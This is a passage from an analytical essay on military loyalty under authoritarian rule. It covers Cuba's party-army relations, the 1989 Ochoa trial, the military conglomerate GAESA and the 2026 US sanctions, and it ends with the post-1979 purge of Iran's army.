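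All the party members in a small unit, whatever their rank, belonged to the same cell. Members in a battalion elected a party bureau by secret ballot. In brigades, divisions and armies, political sections handled the party's work, and the party's leaders in the armed forces appointed the sections' members. A political directorate in the armed forces ministry stood above the sections. Its chief was a deputy minister who also sat on the General Staff.

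The American *Handbook on the Cuban Armed Forces* (1979) describes the chief of the General Staff as supervising this directorate. This was close to the reverse of the arrangement in North Korea, where the political officers' headquarters ranks above the General Staff. Military counterintelligence had a separate directorate in the same ministry. Command, political work and security were therefore all under one minister, Fidel's brother Raúl Castro, who had held the post since October 1959.

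Raúl Castro said that the party's army statutes rested on the principle that a chief's order was law. The statutes banned any discussion of military orders at party meetings. Higher party bodies could hold a commander to account for political work, but only senior officers could judge the commander's military decisions.

Party officials complained that these limits stopped them from correcting officers' faults, while some officers took any criticism of their unit as criticism of themselves. In 1966 Raúl Castro allowed party members to criticise the general running of a unit in a comradely way, but kept the restrictions on criticising its commander. He argued that the army had led the revolution before the party existed.

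LeoGrande concludes that the political department helped commanders motivate their troops and was never meant to supervise the armed forces or keep them loyal. Loyalty came from the senior officers' personal ties to the Castros, who had led them in the guerrilla war. The brothers also dealt with trouble in person. In October 1959, Huber Matos, the commander in Camagüey province, resigned with fourteen other officers in protest at Raúl's appointment. Fidel went to Camagüey and arrested Matos himself.

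### Civic soldiers

LeoGrande argues more broadly that Cuba's army built the party inside its own ranks and then had great influence over the rest of it. The commission through which the party was supposed to direct the armed forces consisted entirely of serving officers, and the army's own party committees had no civilian members. A civilian official who wanted to discipline the army through the party would therefore have needed army officers to do it. Officers also sat on party committees at every level outside the army.

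The political scientist Jorge Domínguez called these officers "civic soldiers", meaning soldiers who governed large parts of both military and civilian life and had educated themselves for both. In the 1969–70 sugar harvest, for instance, officers ran the sugar industry at almost every level, and 100,000 troops, nearly half the armed forces, worked in agriculture. They cut a fifth of the crop. The country still produced only 8.5 million tons of sugar, short of its target of ten million.

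Nearly 70 per cent of the members of the party's first Central Committee, appointed in 1965, had military experience, 58 per cent had direct military duties and 44 per cent were on active service. These commonly cited figures come from Domínguez and are repeated in Mujal-León's *Exceptionalism and Beyond*. LeoGrande puts serving officers at 56 per cent, probably because LeoGrande counts the Interior Ministry, which ran the police and state security, as part of the armed forces. Both figures are far above the Soviet average of 9.3 per cent between 1952 and 1961. In China, whose communists had also won power with a guerrilla army, officers made up only 22.9 per cent of the Central Committee elected at the party's eighth congress.

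Cuba could do without strong political officers in the 1960s partly because the same people led the party and the army, so neither had much reason to fight the other. But this also left few outsiders to notice when something went wrong in the army.

The overlap shrank after 1970. The army turned to Soviet training and to wars in Africa, and officers' share of the Central Committee fell to 29.8 per cent in 1975. LeoGrande warned in 1977 that the party's weak controls would matter more once younger officers, who had not fought beside the Castros, reached the top. By the 1980s the brothers had doubts about the army. According to *From Fidelismo to Raulismo*, at least 56,000 soldiers deserted between 1983 and 1987. But General Ochoa, who caused the crisis of 1989, was from the older generation and had joined the Castros' guerrillas as a teenager.

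### Ochoa and the war in Angola

Arnaldo Ochoa had fought in Cuba and Venezuela, led Cuban troops to victory in Ethiopia and advised Nicaragua's army. In 1984 he became one of five commanders to hold the title Hero of the Republic. In 1987 the Castros sent him to command Cuba's forces in Angola, where some 50,000 Cubans were helping the government against South Africa and Angolan rebels. He was little known to the Cuban public, but officers who had served under him spoke of him with admiration even while condemning him, according to an account in The New York Review of Books in December 1989.

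Ochoa's closest supervisor in Angola was Fidel Castro, who later boasted of running the campaign by cable from Havana. Castro said he had rejected four strategies Ochoa proposed in 1988. He also complained in one cable that "something is going wrong in the transmission of orders", which suggests that Ochoa was ignoring some of them. Castro then began to bypass him and deal with the field commander in the south, Leopoldo Cintra Frías. Castro read his own cables to the public but not Ochoa's replies.

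Ochoa came home in January 1989, and Fidel and Raúl Castro approved him as the next commander of the Western Army, which defended Havana. He was due to take over on 14 June. On 29 May Raúl and two other senior officers confronted him for three hours. Raúl said later that Ochoa had been giving presents to his future subordinates to put them in his debt. Ochoa had also asked for command of the region's air and naval forces, which no previous commander had held. The authorities arrested him on 12 June.

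Three days later Raúl Castro tried to explain the arrest to the officers of the Western Army. He banged the podium, shouted that soldiers could hold any opinion but had to carry out orders, and invited people who disliked Cuban socialism to leave for Hungary or Poland. The official transcript left out his outbursts.

### The honour tribunal and the court martial

On 25 June Ochoa appeared before an honour tribunal of 47 generals and admirals. Raúl Castro opened it by demanding "exemplary punishment" and attacking Ochoa's character. Ochoa confessed to everything, called himself a traitor and said that treason deserved death. The tribunal asked him no questions, and the next day it expelled him from the armed forces. By judging him together, the officers publicly shared responsibility for his fall, which would have made it harder for any of them to defend him later.

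A court martial of Ochoa and 13 other officers of the army and the Interior Ministry began on 30 June. The prosecutor, Brigadier General Juan Escalona, who was also the justice minister, asked for seven death sentences, and the court imposed four after a four-day trial, according to Amnesty International's *Cuba* (1989). The other ten defendants received ten to thirty years in prison. The Council of State, a 29-member body led by Fidel Castro, confirmed the death sentences. At dawn on 13 July a firing squad shot Ochoa, his aide Captain Jorge Martínez, Colonel Antonio de la Guardia of the Interior Ministry and de la Guardia's assistant, Major Amado Padrón.

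The trial combined two cases. De la Guardia ran a secret unit that smuggled American goods past the US trade embargo and had begun trafficking cocaine. Ochoa had traded on the black market in Angola and considered a drug deal of his own.

| Defendant | Accusation | Evidence | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Guardia's group | Moved six tons of cocaine for $3.4 million | Detailed testimony that matched confessions in Miami; cocaine and $1.1 million in cash | Whether their superiors knew |
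| Ochoa | Enriched himself on the black market in Angola | Sales of sugar, ivory and diamonds | Much of the trade supplied his troops; the diamonds fetched only $3,500 |
| Ochoa | Stole $161,000 from Nicaragua's army in a failed arms deal | $115,000 in a Panamanian account in Martínez's name | Ochoa said he meant to return the money |
| Ochoa | Planned to ship cocaine to the United States | Martínez's visit to the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar in Colombia in May 1988 | No shipment followed |

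Newspapers often treated the two cases as one. The Los Angeles Times article *Cuban War Hero, 3 Others Executed by Firing Squad* reported that the tribunal had convicted all 14 of helping to smuggle the six tons. But even the Castros never claimed that Ochoa took part in de la Guardia's shipments. The plan to work with Escobar could have justified a prosecution, though it was a weak basis for an execution.

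The confessions should be read with caution. Defence lawyers ranked below the men they represented and hardly defended them. Martínez's lawyer asked him only whether he knew he had taken part in a grave and reckless act, and Martínez said he did. The government also edited the recordings before broadcasting them. Still, The New York Review of Books judged that the witnesses agreed on too many small details for the whole trial to have been scripted.

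### Who found out

American agents discovered the cocaine ring first. In May 1987 an informant for the US Drug Enforcement Administration flew 400 kilograms of cocaine to a Cuban military airbase. The agency also filmed two of de la Guardia's partners, Reinaldo Ruiz and his son Rubén, boasting in Miami about their work in Cuba. Prosecutors indicted the Ruizes in February 1988, and their cooperation with Cuban officials became public.

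In Fidel Castro's version, he learned of possible trafficking only in 1989, when friends in Colombia warned him that a drug cartel was going to complain about lost cocaine. In April he ordered counterintelligence to investigate, and by early June its officers were tracking Padrón. It is not clear which ministry they worked for. Castro also said that nobody connected Ochoa with drugs until after his arrest, when investigators searched Martínez's house and found a room card from a hotel in Medellín, the cartel's home city. If that is true, cocaine cannot have been the reason for arresting Ochoa.

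The political sections play no part in any of these accounts. In Angola, Ochoa's quartermasters traded on his orders and regarded it as normal work. If the party's rules of the 1960s still applied, no party cell could have discussed those orders. The Interior Ministry's intelligence chief in Angola was no check on Ochoa either. He was Patricio de la Guardia, Antonio's twin brother, and he received a thirty-year sentence for his part in Ochoa's businesses. As in North Korea's Sixth Corps, an officer who could have reported the commander had joined in the trade instead.

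Political officers may have reported something about Ochoa that was never made public. Some officers said that he had grown bored with party activities, which a political section could easily have noticed. But the government wanted the trial to teach political lessons, so it would have had good reason to praise party members who had exposed a corrupt general. According to *From Fidelismo to Raulismo*, the government strengthened the political directorate and expanded ideological training after the trial, so the leaders probably thought the party had been too weak in the army.

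### Trafficking, rivalry or reform

The Castros said they were punishing drug traffickers and corrupt officers. Lupsha (1991), in *Cuba's Recent Involvement in Drug Trafficking*, largely accepts that de la Guardia's group acted without permission, out of ambition and a misguided wish to earn foreign currency for Cuba. The defendants' statements make this less certain. De la Guardia said he had paid $1.3 million into Interior Ministry accounts in 1989 alone while concealing its source. Nearly everyone involved said they had believed the trade was authorised. Lupsha points out that the case was bad for the Castros either way, because they had approved of trafficking or lost control of their officers.

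American drug-enforcement officials thought that Fidel Castro exposed the ring to clear his government's name. The timing fits, because the Ruizes pleaded guilty in March 1989. Time's *Cuba No Clemency for a Hero* reported that Castro, in the speech rejecting the four men's appeals, said he hoped Cuba and the United States could now cooperate against drug smuggling. This motive explains the prosecution of de la Guardia well, but not why Ochoa was arrested on other grounds two days before he was to take command around Havana.

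The Heritage Foundation's *Castro's Show Trials Do Not Mean an End to Cuba's Drug Trade* calls Ochoa's execution the purge of a political rival. The foundation is a conservative American think tank and was arguing for a tougher embargo, but its explanation fits the timing of the arrest. Ochoa was a popular general with a habit of ignoring orders, and he was about to take command of the troops nearest the capital. *From Fidelismo to Raulismo* makes the case more cautiously, describing Ochoa as someone discontented officers might have rallied around rather than an active plotter.

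No good evidence of a plot has emerged. Rafael del Pino, a Cuban general who had defected in 1987, spoke of an uprising that the government had prevented, but he had no first-hand knowledge. In court Ochoa dismissed foreign reports of a power struggle, according to Letras Libres (2010). That denial proves little, because the prosecutor had invited it and Ochoa was on trial for his life. The Castros' approval of his new command only months earlier is a stronger argument against a plot. Something must have changed their minds by late May, and the best clues are Raúl's complaints about presents and about criticism of Fidel.

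Other observers suspected that the Castros feared Soviet-style reform. Mikhail Gorbachev had visited Havana in April, and Ochoa had studied at the Frunze academy in Moscow, whose graduates North Korea's rulers also came to distrust. Three weeks after the executions, Cuba banned two Soviet publications that promoted Gorbachev's ideas. But nothing at the trial suggested that Ochoa had a reform programme. He sounded like a tired soldier who thought his superiors had made bad decisions. Fear of reform may still have made the Castros less tolerant of an independent general, even if he was not a reformer.

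Mujal-León, writing about twenty years later, concludes that "we simply do not know" whether there was a conspiracy. Most likely, the Castros arrested Ochoa because he had become too independent, and then used a real drug case to disgrace him. They also seem to have distrusted many other officers. Mujal-León cites one estimate that nearly 70 per cent of the Western Army's officers were transferred or retired after July 1989.

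The army's generals stayed obedient during the purge and accepted the death of a commander they admired, but this does not show that they agreed with it. Máximo Omar Ruiz Matoses, then a lieutenant colonel, called for both Castros to resign at a high-level meeting in 1990 and spent nearly two decades in prison. In an interview reported in *Is the Cuban Military a Friend or Foe* (Flores, 2026), he says that other dissatisfied soldiers stayed in the forces and rose through the ranks. He now campaigns from exile, so he may overestimate the discontent.

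### The army takes over the Interior Ministry

The Interior Ministry lost more from the affair than the army did. On 29 June, a day before the court martial began, Fidel Castro dismissed the interior minister, José Abrahantes, who had held the third most powerful job in Cuba. The police arrested him and four senior colleagues on 31 July. On 1 September a court sentenced him to twenty years in prison for corruption and neglect of duty, though the government never produced evidence linking him directly to Ochoa or the cocaine. He died of a heart attack while serving his sentence.

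His successor was General Abelardo Colomé Ibarra, an army officer close to Raúl Castro. At least ten more of the ministry's leading officers lost their posts. *From Fidelismo to Raulismo* describes the ministry as Raúl's old rival and argues that the Castros used the Ochoa case to put it under Raúl's control.

The Interior Ministry had never been able to fight the army. According to the American handbook of 1979, it had about 4,000 soldiers and 10,000 to 15,000 state security personnel, while the armed forces had roughly 200,000 regulars and ready reservists. The armed forces ministry already controlled the training and weapons of those 4,000 soldiers and could decide where to deploy them in an emergency. *Cuba, a country study* (Rudolph, 1985) adds that military officers filled key posts in the Interior Ministry even then. The takeover therefore completed a process that had begun years before.

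The Interior Ministry was valuable as a counterweight mainly because of the information it supplied. Its officers could investigate soldiers without depending on the army for promotion, and they could tell Fidel Castro things that officials in his brother's ministry might want to hide. Under Colomé, reports from both ministries passed through men close to Raúl. Most rulers would find this dangerous, because a defence minister who also controls the security police can plan a coup and suppress reports of it.

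McMahon and Slantchev's model shows why Raúl was different. Suppose there is no foreign enemy to fight, and attempting a coup reduces the plotter's payoff by 0.2 whether or not it succeeds. An ordinary defence minister gets 0.4 from staying loyal and, with the army alone, has a 0.5 chance of beating the ruler. A coup would gain him 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, less than the 0.2 he would lose by attempting it. If he also controls the security police and his chance rises to 0.8, he would gain 0.4 and should rebel. But a brother who is already second in command and expects to inherit power might value loyalty at 0.8, so he would gain nothing from a coup even with both forces behind him. The numbers are invented, but the last two cases differ only in how much the minister already has to lose.

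Fidel Castro had other protection too. LeoGrande argued in 1977 that Fidel could win any dispute among the leaders by taking a side. He also looked for rival factions among 49 former guerrilla officers who held high posts. Those who had fought under Fidel and those who had fought under Raúl held similar shares of the top military jobs, and he found no sign of serious conflict between them. Cuba also had a territorial militia outside the regular army, with 1.2 million members in 1985. When Fidel fell ill in 2006, he handed power to his brother Raúl, the minister who might have seized it.

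A ruler without such a relative would take a much greater risk. Iran's leaders kept the Revolutionary Guards separate from an army they distrusted. According to the Gordon Institute's *Cuba Military Culture*, Cuba's Interior Ministry still handles everyday repression, which lets the army keep its image as the people's army. Army officers could run the security police without their soldiers doing its work. The arrangement also made it harder to expose corruption involving both ministries, just as the armed forces were expanding into business.

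## Cuba: the armed forces' businesses as a reason to stay loyal

Soviet aid to Cuba ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Cuban output fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993, years Fidel Castro called a "special period in time of peace". The armed forces ran short of fuel and spare parts, and the government cut their budget and troop numbers. Military leaders built companies, which give senior officers something to lose if the government falls.

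### From soldiers to hotel managers

The armed forces have shrunk by nearly four-fifths, from more than 235,000 troops to about 50,000, according to a CNN analysis summarised in Diario de Cuba's *CNN: el Ejército cubano es 'una sombra'* (2026). Most of their MiG fighters probably no longer fly, and recent official footage shows oxen towing anti-aircraft weapons. There is no sign that the cuts caused a mutiny.

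The army had some experience of business before the crisis. In 1973 it created the Army of Working Youth so that combat units no longer had to supply farm labour. In the 1980s the armed forces ministry built factories to make basic supplies. It lacked managers, so it sent hundreds of its people to study management in Western Europe and Asia. LeoGrande tells this history in *The Party and the Army*, published in World Politics Review.

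When Soviet aid stopped, the army first grew food for its own troops and then for civilians too. It used foreign investors' money to turn the departed Soviet advisers' rest facilities into hotels. Its tourism company, Gaviota, became one of the largest on the island. The army later moved into telecommunications, foreign trade and shops. According to Ramos Guzman's *Far Away from the Revolution* (2011), the government also gave the army control of the sugar industry.

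Officers obeyed through the worst of the shock in the early 1990s, when the armed forces' businesses were still small, which weakens the theory that profits bought their loyalty. LeoGrande puts more weight on political power. Officers who help to run a country have a reason to defend its government even without business profits. While Raúl Castro was president, four of the 13 members of the party's Political Bureau were serving generals and a fifth was a retired officer, not counting Raúl himself.

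### What GAESA owns

GAESA, the holding company for these businesses, dates from the 1990s. It grew fastest after Raúl Castro became president in 2008, when it began absorbing other state business groups. Besides Gaviota, its main holdings include the trading companies CIMEX and TRD Caribe, the Banco Financiero Internacional and the port of Mariel, according to the economist Vidal's *GAESA, the Invisible Elephant in Cuba's Macroeconomic Stabilization* (2025). GAESA also handles money that Cubans abroad send home. AM 920 The Answer's *Rubio defends new US sanctions on Cuba, targeting military-run conglomerate GAESA* also lists currency exchange bureaus, car rentals and travel agencies among its businesses.

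Formally, GAESA belongs to the armed forces ministry. General Luis Alberto Rodríguez López-Calleja, Raúl Castro's former son-in-law and a member of the Political Bureau, ran it until he died in 2022. Brigadier General Ania Guillermina Lastres Morera now heads it. Ricardo Zúñiga, a former American official who took part in Barack Obama's opening to Cuba, told 14ymedio (2026) that real power in the country lies with "a consortium" that includes the leaders of the armed forces. If so, a small group of officers and Castro relatives probably makes GAESA's main decisions in practice.

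Civilian officials have almost no control over GAESA. elTOQUE's *Why Gaesa Is Not Under the Control of Cuba’s Comptroller* reports that the comptroller, Gladys Bejerano, confirmed she had no authority over the company and said its "superior discipline" made her supervision unnecessary. Vidal writes that GAESA pays no taxes, sends no dividends to the state budget and does not report to the National Assembly. Cuba's political sections have no known role in GAESA, whereas North Korea's political officers audit the army's businesses, though with poor results.

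Outsiders could only guess at GAESA's size until 2025, when El Nuevo Herald, a Miami newspaper, published GAESA's leaked accounts for 2023 and 2024. Vidal calculates from these accounts that its gross profit equals about 37 per cent of Cuba's gross domestic product (GDP). Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, so it is fairly close to the value added that GDP measures. Vidal also finds that GAESA's revenue is 3.2 times that of the state budget, but revenue is a weaker measure of GAESA's weight in the economy because it includes the full price of imported goods that GAESA resells.

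*Economic Power of Cuba's Military and GAESA* (Flores, 2026) cites another economist, Emilio Morales, who estimates that the military controls more than 70 per cent of the economy and 95 per cent of its financial resources. Control is a broader and vaguer measure than output. A company that holds most of the country's dollars has power over businesses it does not own, since they need dollars to import. Morales also publishes through Cuba Siglo 21, a think tank that circulates exiled officers' appeals against the government.

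Vidal's figure is the better guide because it comes from accounts, but no outside auditor has checked them. The result also depends on the exchange rate used. Cuba had official rates of both 24 and 120 pesos to the dollar in those years, so the choice could change the result by up to a factor of five.

The accounts also list $14.5 billion in liquid dollar reserves. Vidal cautions that not all of this is spare cash, because the balance has been as low as $9 billion and GAESA needs part of it to pay for imports. But he concludes that GAESA, rather than the central bank, holds the country's foreign reserves. Any new government would need that money from its first day, which gives the officers who control it a strong position in negotiations.

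### An inequality for loyalty

Suppose an officer is deciding whether to side with the government's opponents. Let *R* be the income that the officer receives only because the regime is in power. If the officer defects, the attempt succeeds with probability *p* and brings a gain *G*. If it fails, the officer suffers a punishment *C*. The officer stays loyal as long as

*R* > *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

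A general who manages but does not own army hotels has a high *R*, because dismissal would end the income from them. A captain in an ordinary infantry company gets nothing from the hotels and so has an *R* of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both expect a gain of 60 if they defect successfully and a punishment worth 50 if they fail.

| Officer | *R* | *p* | Expected gain from defecting | Choice |
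|---|---|---|---|---|
| General with hotels | 100 | 0.6 | 36 − 20 = 16 | Loyal |
| Captain | 0 | 0.6 | 36 − 20 = 16 | Defects |
| Captain, when the opposition is weaker | 0 | 0.4 | 24 − 30 = −6 | Loyal |
| General whose hotels are nearly worthless | 10 | 0.6 | 36 − 20 = 16 | Defects |

The general's hotel profits would be enough to keep him loyal even if success were certain, because loyalty is worth 100 to him and success only 60. The captain stays loyal only while the chance of success is below about 45 per cent, so his loyalty depends on fear. Security officers can strengthen that fear by making failure more likely and punishment worse.

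Some evidence from Cuba supports the difference between the two officers. Laura Tedesco and Rut Diamint, two Argentine academics who study Latin American armies, told García Aguilera (2026) in *A Transition Without Negotiation With the Military Would Be Very Difficult* that people connected to the military's companies have more privileges than other members of the armed forces. Vidal adds that GAESA earns largely in dollars but pays most of its staff in pesos, so even working for the company does not guarantee a share of the profits.

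Nobody has published good evidence of what a general earns from GAESA. The leaked accounts cover the company's finances but not its managers' private incomes. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, says the profits enrich "a few regime insiders", but he said this while defending sanctions. Some of the reward may take other forms, such as a house, foreign travel or a job for a relative.

To put down a protest, even well-paid generals need captains to pass on their orders and conscripts to carry them out. GAESA therefore probably does more to prevent a coup by senior officers than to ensure that troops would fire on a crowd.

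### The protests of July 2021

On 11 July 2021 thousands of Cubans demonstrated in towns across the island over shortages, blackouts and the lack of political freedom. President Miguel Díaz-Canel called government supporters into the streets and said the order to fight had been given. Diario de Cuba's *Militares exiliados llaman a sus compañeros en Cuba a ser 'dignos mambises'* (2026) holds several of the country's highest-ranking officers responsible for carrying out Díaz-Canel's order to crush the protests. There is no public evidence that any unit refused.

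The 2021 protests were a limited test of the army because the police and the Interior Ministry's special troops handled most of the response on the streets. The Gordon Institute writes that the army intervenes directly only when unrest threatens the system as a whole. In the early 2000s, most specialists on the Cuban armed forces expected many commanders to refuse to use lethal force against civilians if there was large-scale violence. The 2021 protests did not prove them wrong, because the army is not known to have received an order to fire on crowds.

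The inequality doesn't help distinguish between the explanations here, because even a captain with no income from GAESA had good reason to obey. The protesters had no national organisation and the government regained control within days, so an officer would have thought the chance of success very low.

### Blackouts, sanctions and appeals in 2026

The crisis of 2026 has put more pressure on the generals' side of the inequality. In January President Donald Trump declared a national emergency over Cuba, and on 1 May he signed an order aimed at the people and companies that sustain the Cuban government. Under the order, the United States may freeze the assets of foreigners who work in Cuba's energy, defence, mining, financial or security sectors (Federal Register, 2026). It may also sanction Cuban officials, the adult relatives of anyone sanctioned under the order, and foreign banks that handle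 significant transactions for them.

Rubio named GAESA under the order on 7 May. Debevoise's *Trump Administration Significantly Expands Cuba Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that Washington had already blocked the company's American assets. The main change was the threat to foreign firms that do business with it. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, gave those firms until 5 June to end their dealings. By 4 June the United States had also blocked the armed forces ministry and the Interior Ministry under the same order, and OFAC (2026) warned that the risk extended to any company in which either ministry or GAESA owned at least half. In August the United States sanctioned the armed forces minister, Álvaro López Miera, according to Reuters' *US Sanctions Cuban Military Officials, Firms Tied to Weapons Procurement* (2026).

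GAESA responded by moving assets out of its own name. On 25 June it sold the assets of the Mariel container terminal to a company linked to the transport ministry, two days after Washington sanctioned the GAESA subsidiary that oversaw container traffic there. *Is GAESA Crumbling?* (Garcia, 2026) reports that analysts and opposition figures think the same people remained in control. AFP's *Conglomerado militar cubano reestructura empresas en medio de sanciones de Washington* (2026) cites several sources who said GAESA was shedding companies to protect its foreign partners from sanctions. In November Morales said the military was also using small private firms as intermediaries, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos estrecha el cerco energético sobre GAESA* (2026).

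Ordinary Cubans have had a much worse year. The Rio Times' *Who Runs Cuba's Economy, the Key Players in 2026* (2026) cites a forecast that the economy will shrink by 10.3 per cent. People have gone into the streets banging pots because of blackouts. CiberCuba's *Cuba Under Patrols, Blackouts, and Fear* (2026) reports that the rights group Cubalex counted 31 significant events related to security, defence and repression in March. Cubalex concluded that the government had moved from preventing unrest to directly controlling public space. In July senior commanders briefed Díaz-Canel on keeping order in local communities. The government has held more national defence days since January, telling Cubans that an American attack may be close.

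Exiled officers have tried to turn the armed forces against him. A group led by Rafael del Pino, the general who defected in 1987, appealed in May to mothers not to let their sons die for the Castro family. In July it asked generals and colonels whether they were going to defend "the first monarchy of Latin America", mocking the growing public role of Raúl Castro's grandson, Raúl Guillermo Rodríguez Castro. The group urged them to take power themselves, together with the people. It says it has anonymous members inside Cuba, which nobody outside can check. Up to early November there was no public sign that any unit had answered the appeals or refused an order.

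If the sanctions had made the hotels nearly worthless, the inequality implies that some generals should defect. None has done so openly, for several possible reasons. Moving assets may have protected much of their income, and an officer who fears arrest may hide any discontent. The sanctions also make defection less attractive, because a general on the American blacklist cannot be sure of getting off it. The State Department's announcement of 4 June, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Sanctions on Cuban Actors Responsible for Subversive Anti-American Activities* (2026), says that Washington may remove names if behaviour changes, but it contains no promise to officers who change sides.

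Foreign pressure may even have drawn officers closer together. The Gordon Institute argued in February, before the sanctions on GAESA, that measures threatening the army's revenue would harden its resistance. Ken Gleiman, the editor of Small Wars Journal, argues more generally that organisation and resources matter more than suffering in producing a revolt. Cuba's officers have the organisation, but surveillance of the armed forces makes a revolt dangerous.

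### Loyal to the party or to the hotels

The businesses may make officers loyal to the assets rather than to the party. A general who mainly wants to keep the hotels could accept any ruler who promised not to take them.

In the earlier example, the general expected to lose the hotels after a change of government and to gain 60 in other ways. If the new rulers let the general keep the hotels, a successful defection is worth 160. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 96 minus an expected loss of 20 from failure, or 76, so the general still prefers the 100 from staying loyal. At 80 per cent, it is 128 − 10 = 118, so the general defects. A general who would never have defected before now does so if the chance of success is above about 71 per cent.

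Tedesco and Diamint also think the Cuban army could accept new rulers. They say it may defend the new regime at first and then adapt when conditions become less favourable, as other Latin American armies have done. They disagree about what would happen to the businesses. Diamint thinks economic reform will meet the least resistance, because officers serve the economic owners and do not give the orders. Tedesco expects senior officers to bargain over their economic and political role, because those connected to companies have so much to lose. Tedesco's view fits GAESA better, since generals have run it and one of them sat on the party's highest body.

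The October 2026 study by CubaxCuba, a civic think tank, examines the bargain that such officers might seek, comparing Cuba with Spain, Chile, Poland and Venezuela. According to Flores, the study warns that an army which negotiates the terms of its own exit can keep its privileges for years, as Chile's did. It recommends first making sure that the armed forces do not oppose democratisation, then putting the chain of command under civilians. GAESA would come under parliamentary control. Doing everything at once could provoke the officers, but waiting too long to deal with the businesses could make them permanent.

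Nobody with much power is publicly offering the deal that would make Cuba's generals switch sides, which is to let them keep their businesses under a new government. The US government has sanctioned their companies, and CubaxCuba wants to put GAESA under democratic oversight. Washington does have contacts with the army. The head of US Southern Command met a deputy armed forces minister at Guantánamo in May, according to Diario de Cuba, but there is no evidence that they discussed the businesses. As long as the generals expect to lose the hotels under any other government, both greed and loyalty give them reason to stay with the party.

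The sanctions could slowly weaken that link. GAESA's managers depend on the regime because it can dismiss them at will. If officers move assets into private firms that they or their relatives own, as Morales's account suggests they might, they could keep some of the income from those assets after a change of government. That income would no longer count towards *R*, and the party would have less to take away from them.

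## Iran: the purge and vetting of the Shah's army after 1979

Unlike Cuba's rulers, Iran's new rulers could not rely on officers who had fought beside them. They inherited the Shah's officers in February 1979, after the army's high command declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. They kept the regular army but removed thousands of its officers and built a second force that could oppose it. Several hundred serving and former soldiers still tried to overthrow the new government in July 1980, about ten weeks before Iraq invaded.

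### Why the army survived

The Fedayin and the Mojahedin, left-wing guerrilla groups that had helped overthrow the Shah, wanted a "people's army" without ranks. Mehdi Bazargan, the provisional prime minister, wanted to keep the existing army's structure and personnel. According to Schahgaldian's RAND study *The Iranian Military Under the Islamic Republic* (1987), which draws heavily on interviews with exiled officers, Khomeini had no consistent view.

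Hassan-Yari (2011), in *The Artesh and Revolution*, argues that Khomeini kept the army because he feared unrest and foreign threats and had no Islamic force to replace it. He also had reason to keep it because dissolving it would have strengthened his rivals, the two guerrilla groups that were asking him to do so. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, cites the historian Steven Ward's estimate that these groups had 15,000 to 20,000 armed fighters. Keeping the army was also less dangerous than it looked, since about 60 per cent of its personnel had deserted by July 1979.

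The army soon proved useful against Kurdish rebels. In the autumn of 1979 the defence minister, Mostafa Chamran, called any request to abolish it "senseless" (Roberts, 1996, *McNair Paper 48*) and promised a purge instead.

### Who judged the officers

The executions began on 15 February 1979 with four generals. Rose (1984), in *The Post-Revolutionary Purge of Iran's Armed Forces*, identifies them as a former head of the secret police, the commander of army aviation, and the military governors of Tehran and Isfahan. As many as 27 more generals had been executed by May. Revolutionary courts judged these men by a broad standard set by Khomeini, under which the guilty were those closest to the Shah and those who had used violence against the revolution.

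Rose accepted a crime as real only if the court record cited a specific act against a named victim on a given date, which suggests that some records lacked these details. Even a serious charge could follow a political quarrel. A Tehran court condemned two generals of the 16th Armoured Division for ordering troops to fire into crowds, after the Mojahedin had already tried to kill them for banning soldiers' councils.

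Local revolutionary committees and Islamic societies, often under left-wing influence, carried out most of the dismissals until late 1979. On each base they picked out people they considered undesirable and sent them to the courts, or worked from lists drawn up in Tehran. They had no common standard. They relied partly on denunciations, because Khomeini and his aides told officers that reporting "corrupt" colleagues was a religious duty. Most of the victims lost only their careers. Some kept their pensions if they stayed in Iran, while others got nothing.

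By the end of the year the purge had reportedly removed all 14 of the army's division commanders. The provisional government filled many senior posts with officers the Shah had dismissed or imprisoned.

Formal screening followed in 1980. The clerics of the Islamic Republican Party revived the Shah's military intelligence organisation as the Political-Ideological Bureau, placed it in the defence ministry and put it in charge of the purge. Chamran said in February that officials were reviewing another 500 to 700 files each week. The Bureau looked for potential disloyalty as well as past crimes. An officer could lose his post for belonging to a group that opposed clerical rule, or for drinking or gambling. Drinking was a poor guide to loyalty, since many officers dismissed for "un-Islamic" behaviour later returned to fight Iraq. The Ideological-Political Organization made such vetting permanent.

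From 1981 the clerics turned on the leftists who had helped them purge the army. They also replaced or retired hundreds of officers appointed by Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, the president they removed that June. In February 1984 they executed Bahram Afzali, a former commander of the navy, during a purge of alleged communists.

### How many officers the purge removed

Even officials in the same ministry disagreed about the size of the purge. Chamran said that the ground forces alone had lost 7,500 people in December 1979 and January 1980. Two weeks later his deputy Ali Khamenei, the future Supreme Leader, put the total so far at about 6,000. *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics* (Gasiorowski 2002) gives a higher figure, but for a period of about ten months.

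| Estimate | Period | Number removed | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasiorowski | September 1979 to July 1980 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Officers |
| Bani-Sadr, cited by Schahgaldian | To September 1980 | Over 12,000 | All ranks |
| Ward, cited by Talmadge | To September 1980 | Perhaps 40 per cent | Officers |
| Schahgaldian | To early 1986 | Over 23,000, including about 17,000 officers | All ranks, with police and gendarmerie |

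Much of the disagreement comes from counting different people over different periods. Schahgaldian's total runs into the sixth year of the war and includes two police forces, which the purge hit hardest. Schahgaldian estimates that the regime removed nearly all of the Shah's 500 or so generals and admirals, 68 per cent of officers from major to colonel, and 45 per cent of all officers. These figures imply an officer corps of about 38,000. If all of Bani-Sadr's 12,000 had been officers, the corps would have lost about 32 per cent of its members before the war. Ward's 40 per cent may leave out the police or include officers who fled, or it may be too high.

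The sources also had different biases. Schahgaldian used press reports and confidential lists from exiles, some of whom believed in an international plot to destroy the army. Rose concluded that the purge had a "relatively limited scope and impact", disagreeing with writers such as Sepehr Zabih, who thought Khomeini wanted the armed forces to disintegrate. Schahgaldian criticised an earlier study by Rose for relying on official data and names in the Tehran press, which would miss secret executions and quiet dismissals. That criticism applies less to Rose's 1984 article, which also used data from three exiled officers, two of whom had worked in the defence ministry's personnel section. Bani-Sadr's figure is probably the best guide to the army that faced Iraq, although he was defending the army against its critics and may have wanted to show that the purge had gone far enough.

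### The Revolutionary Guards

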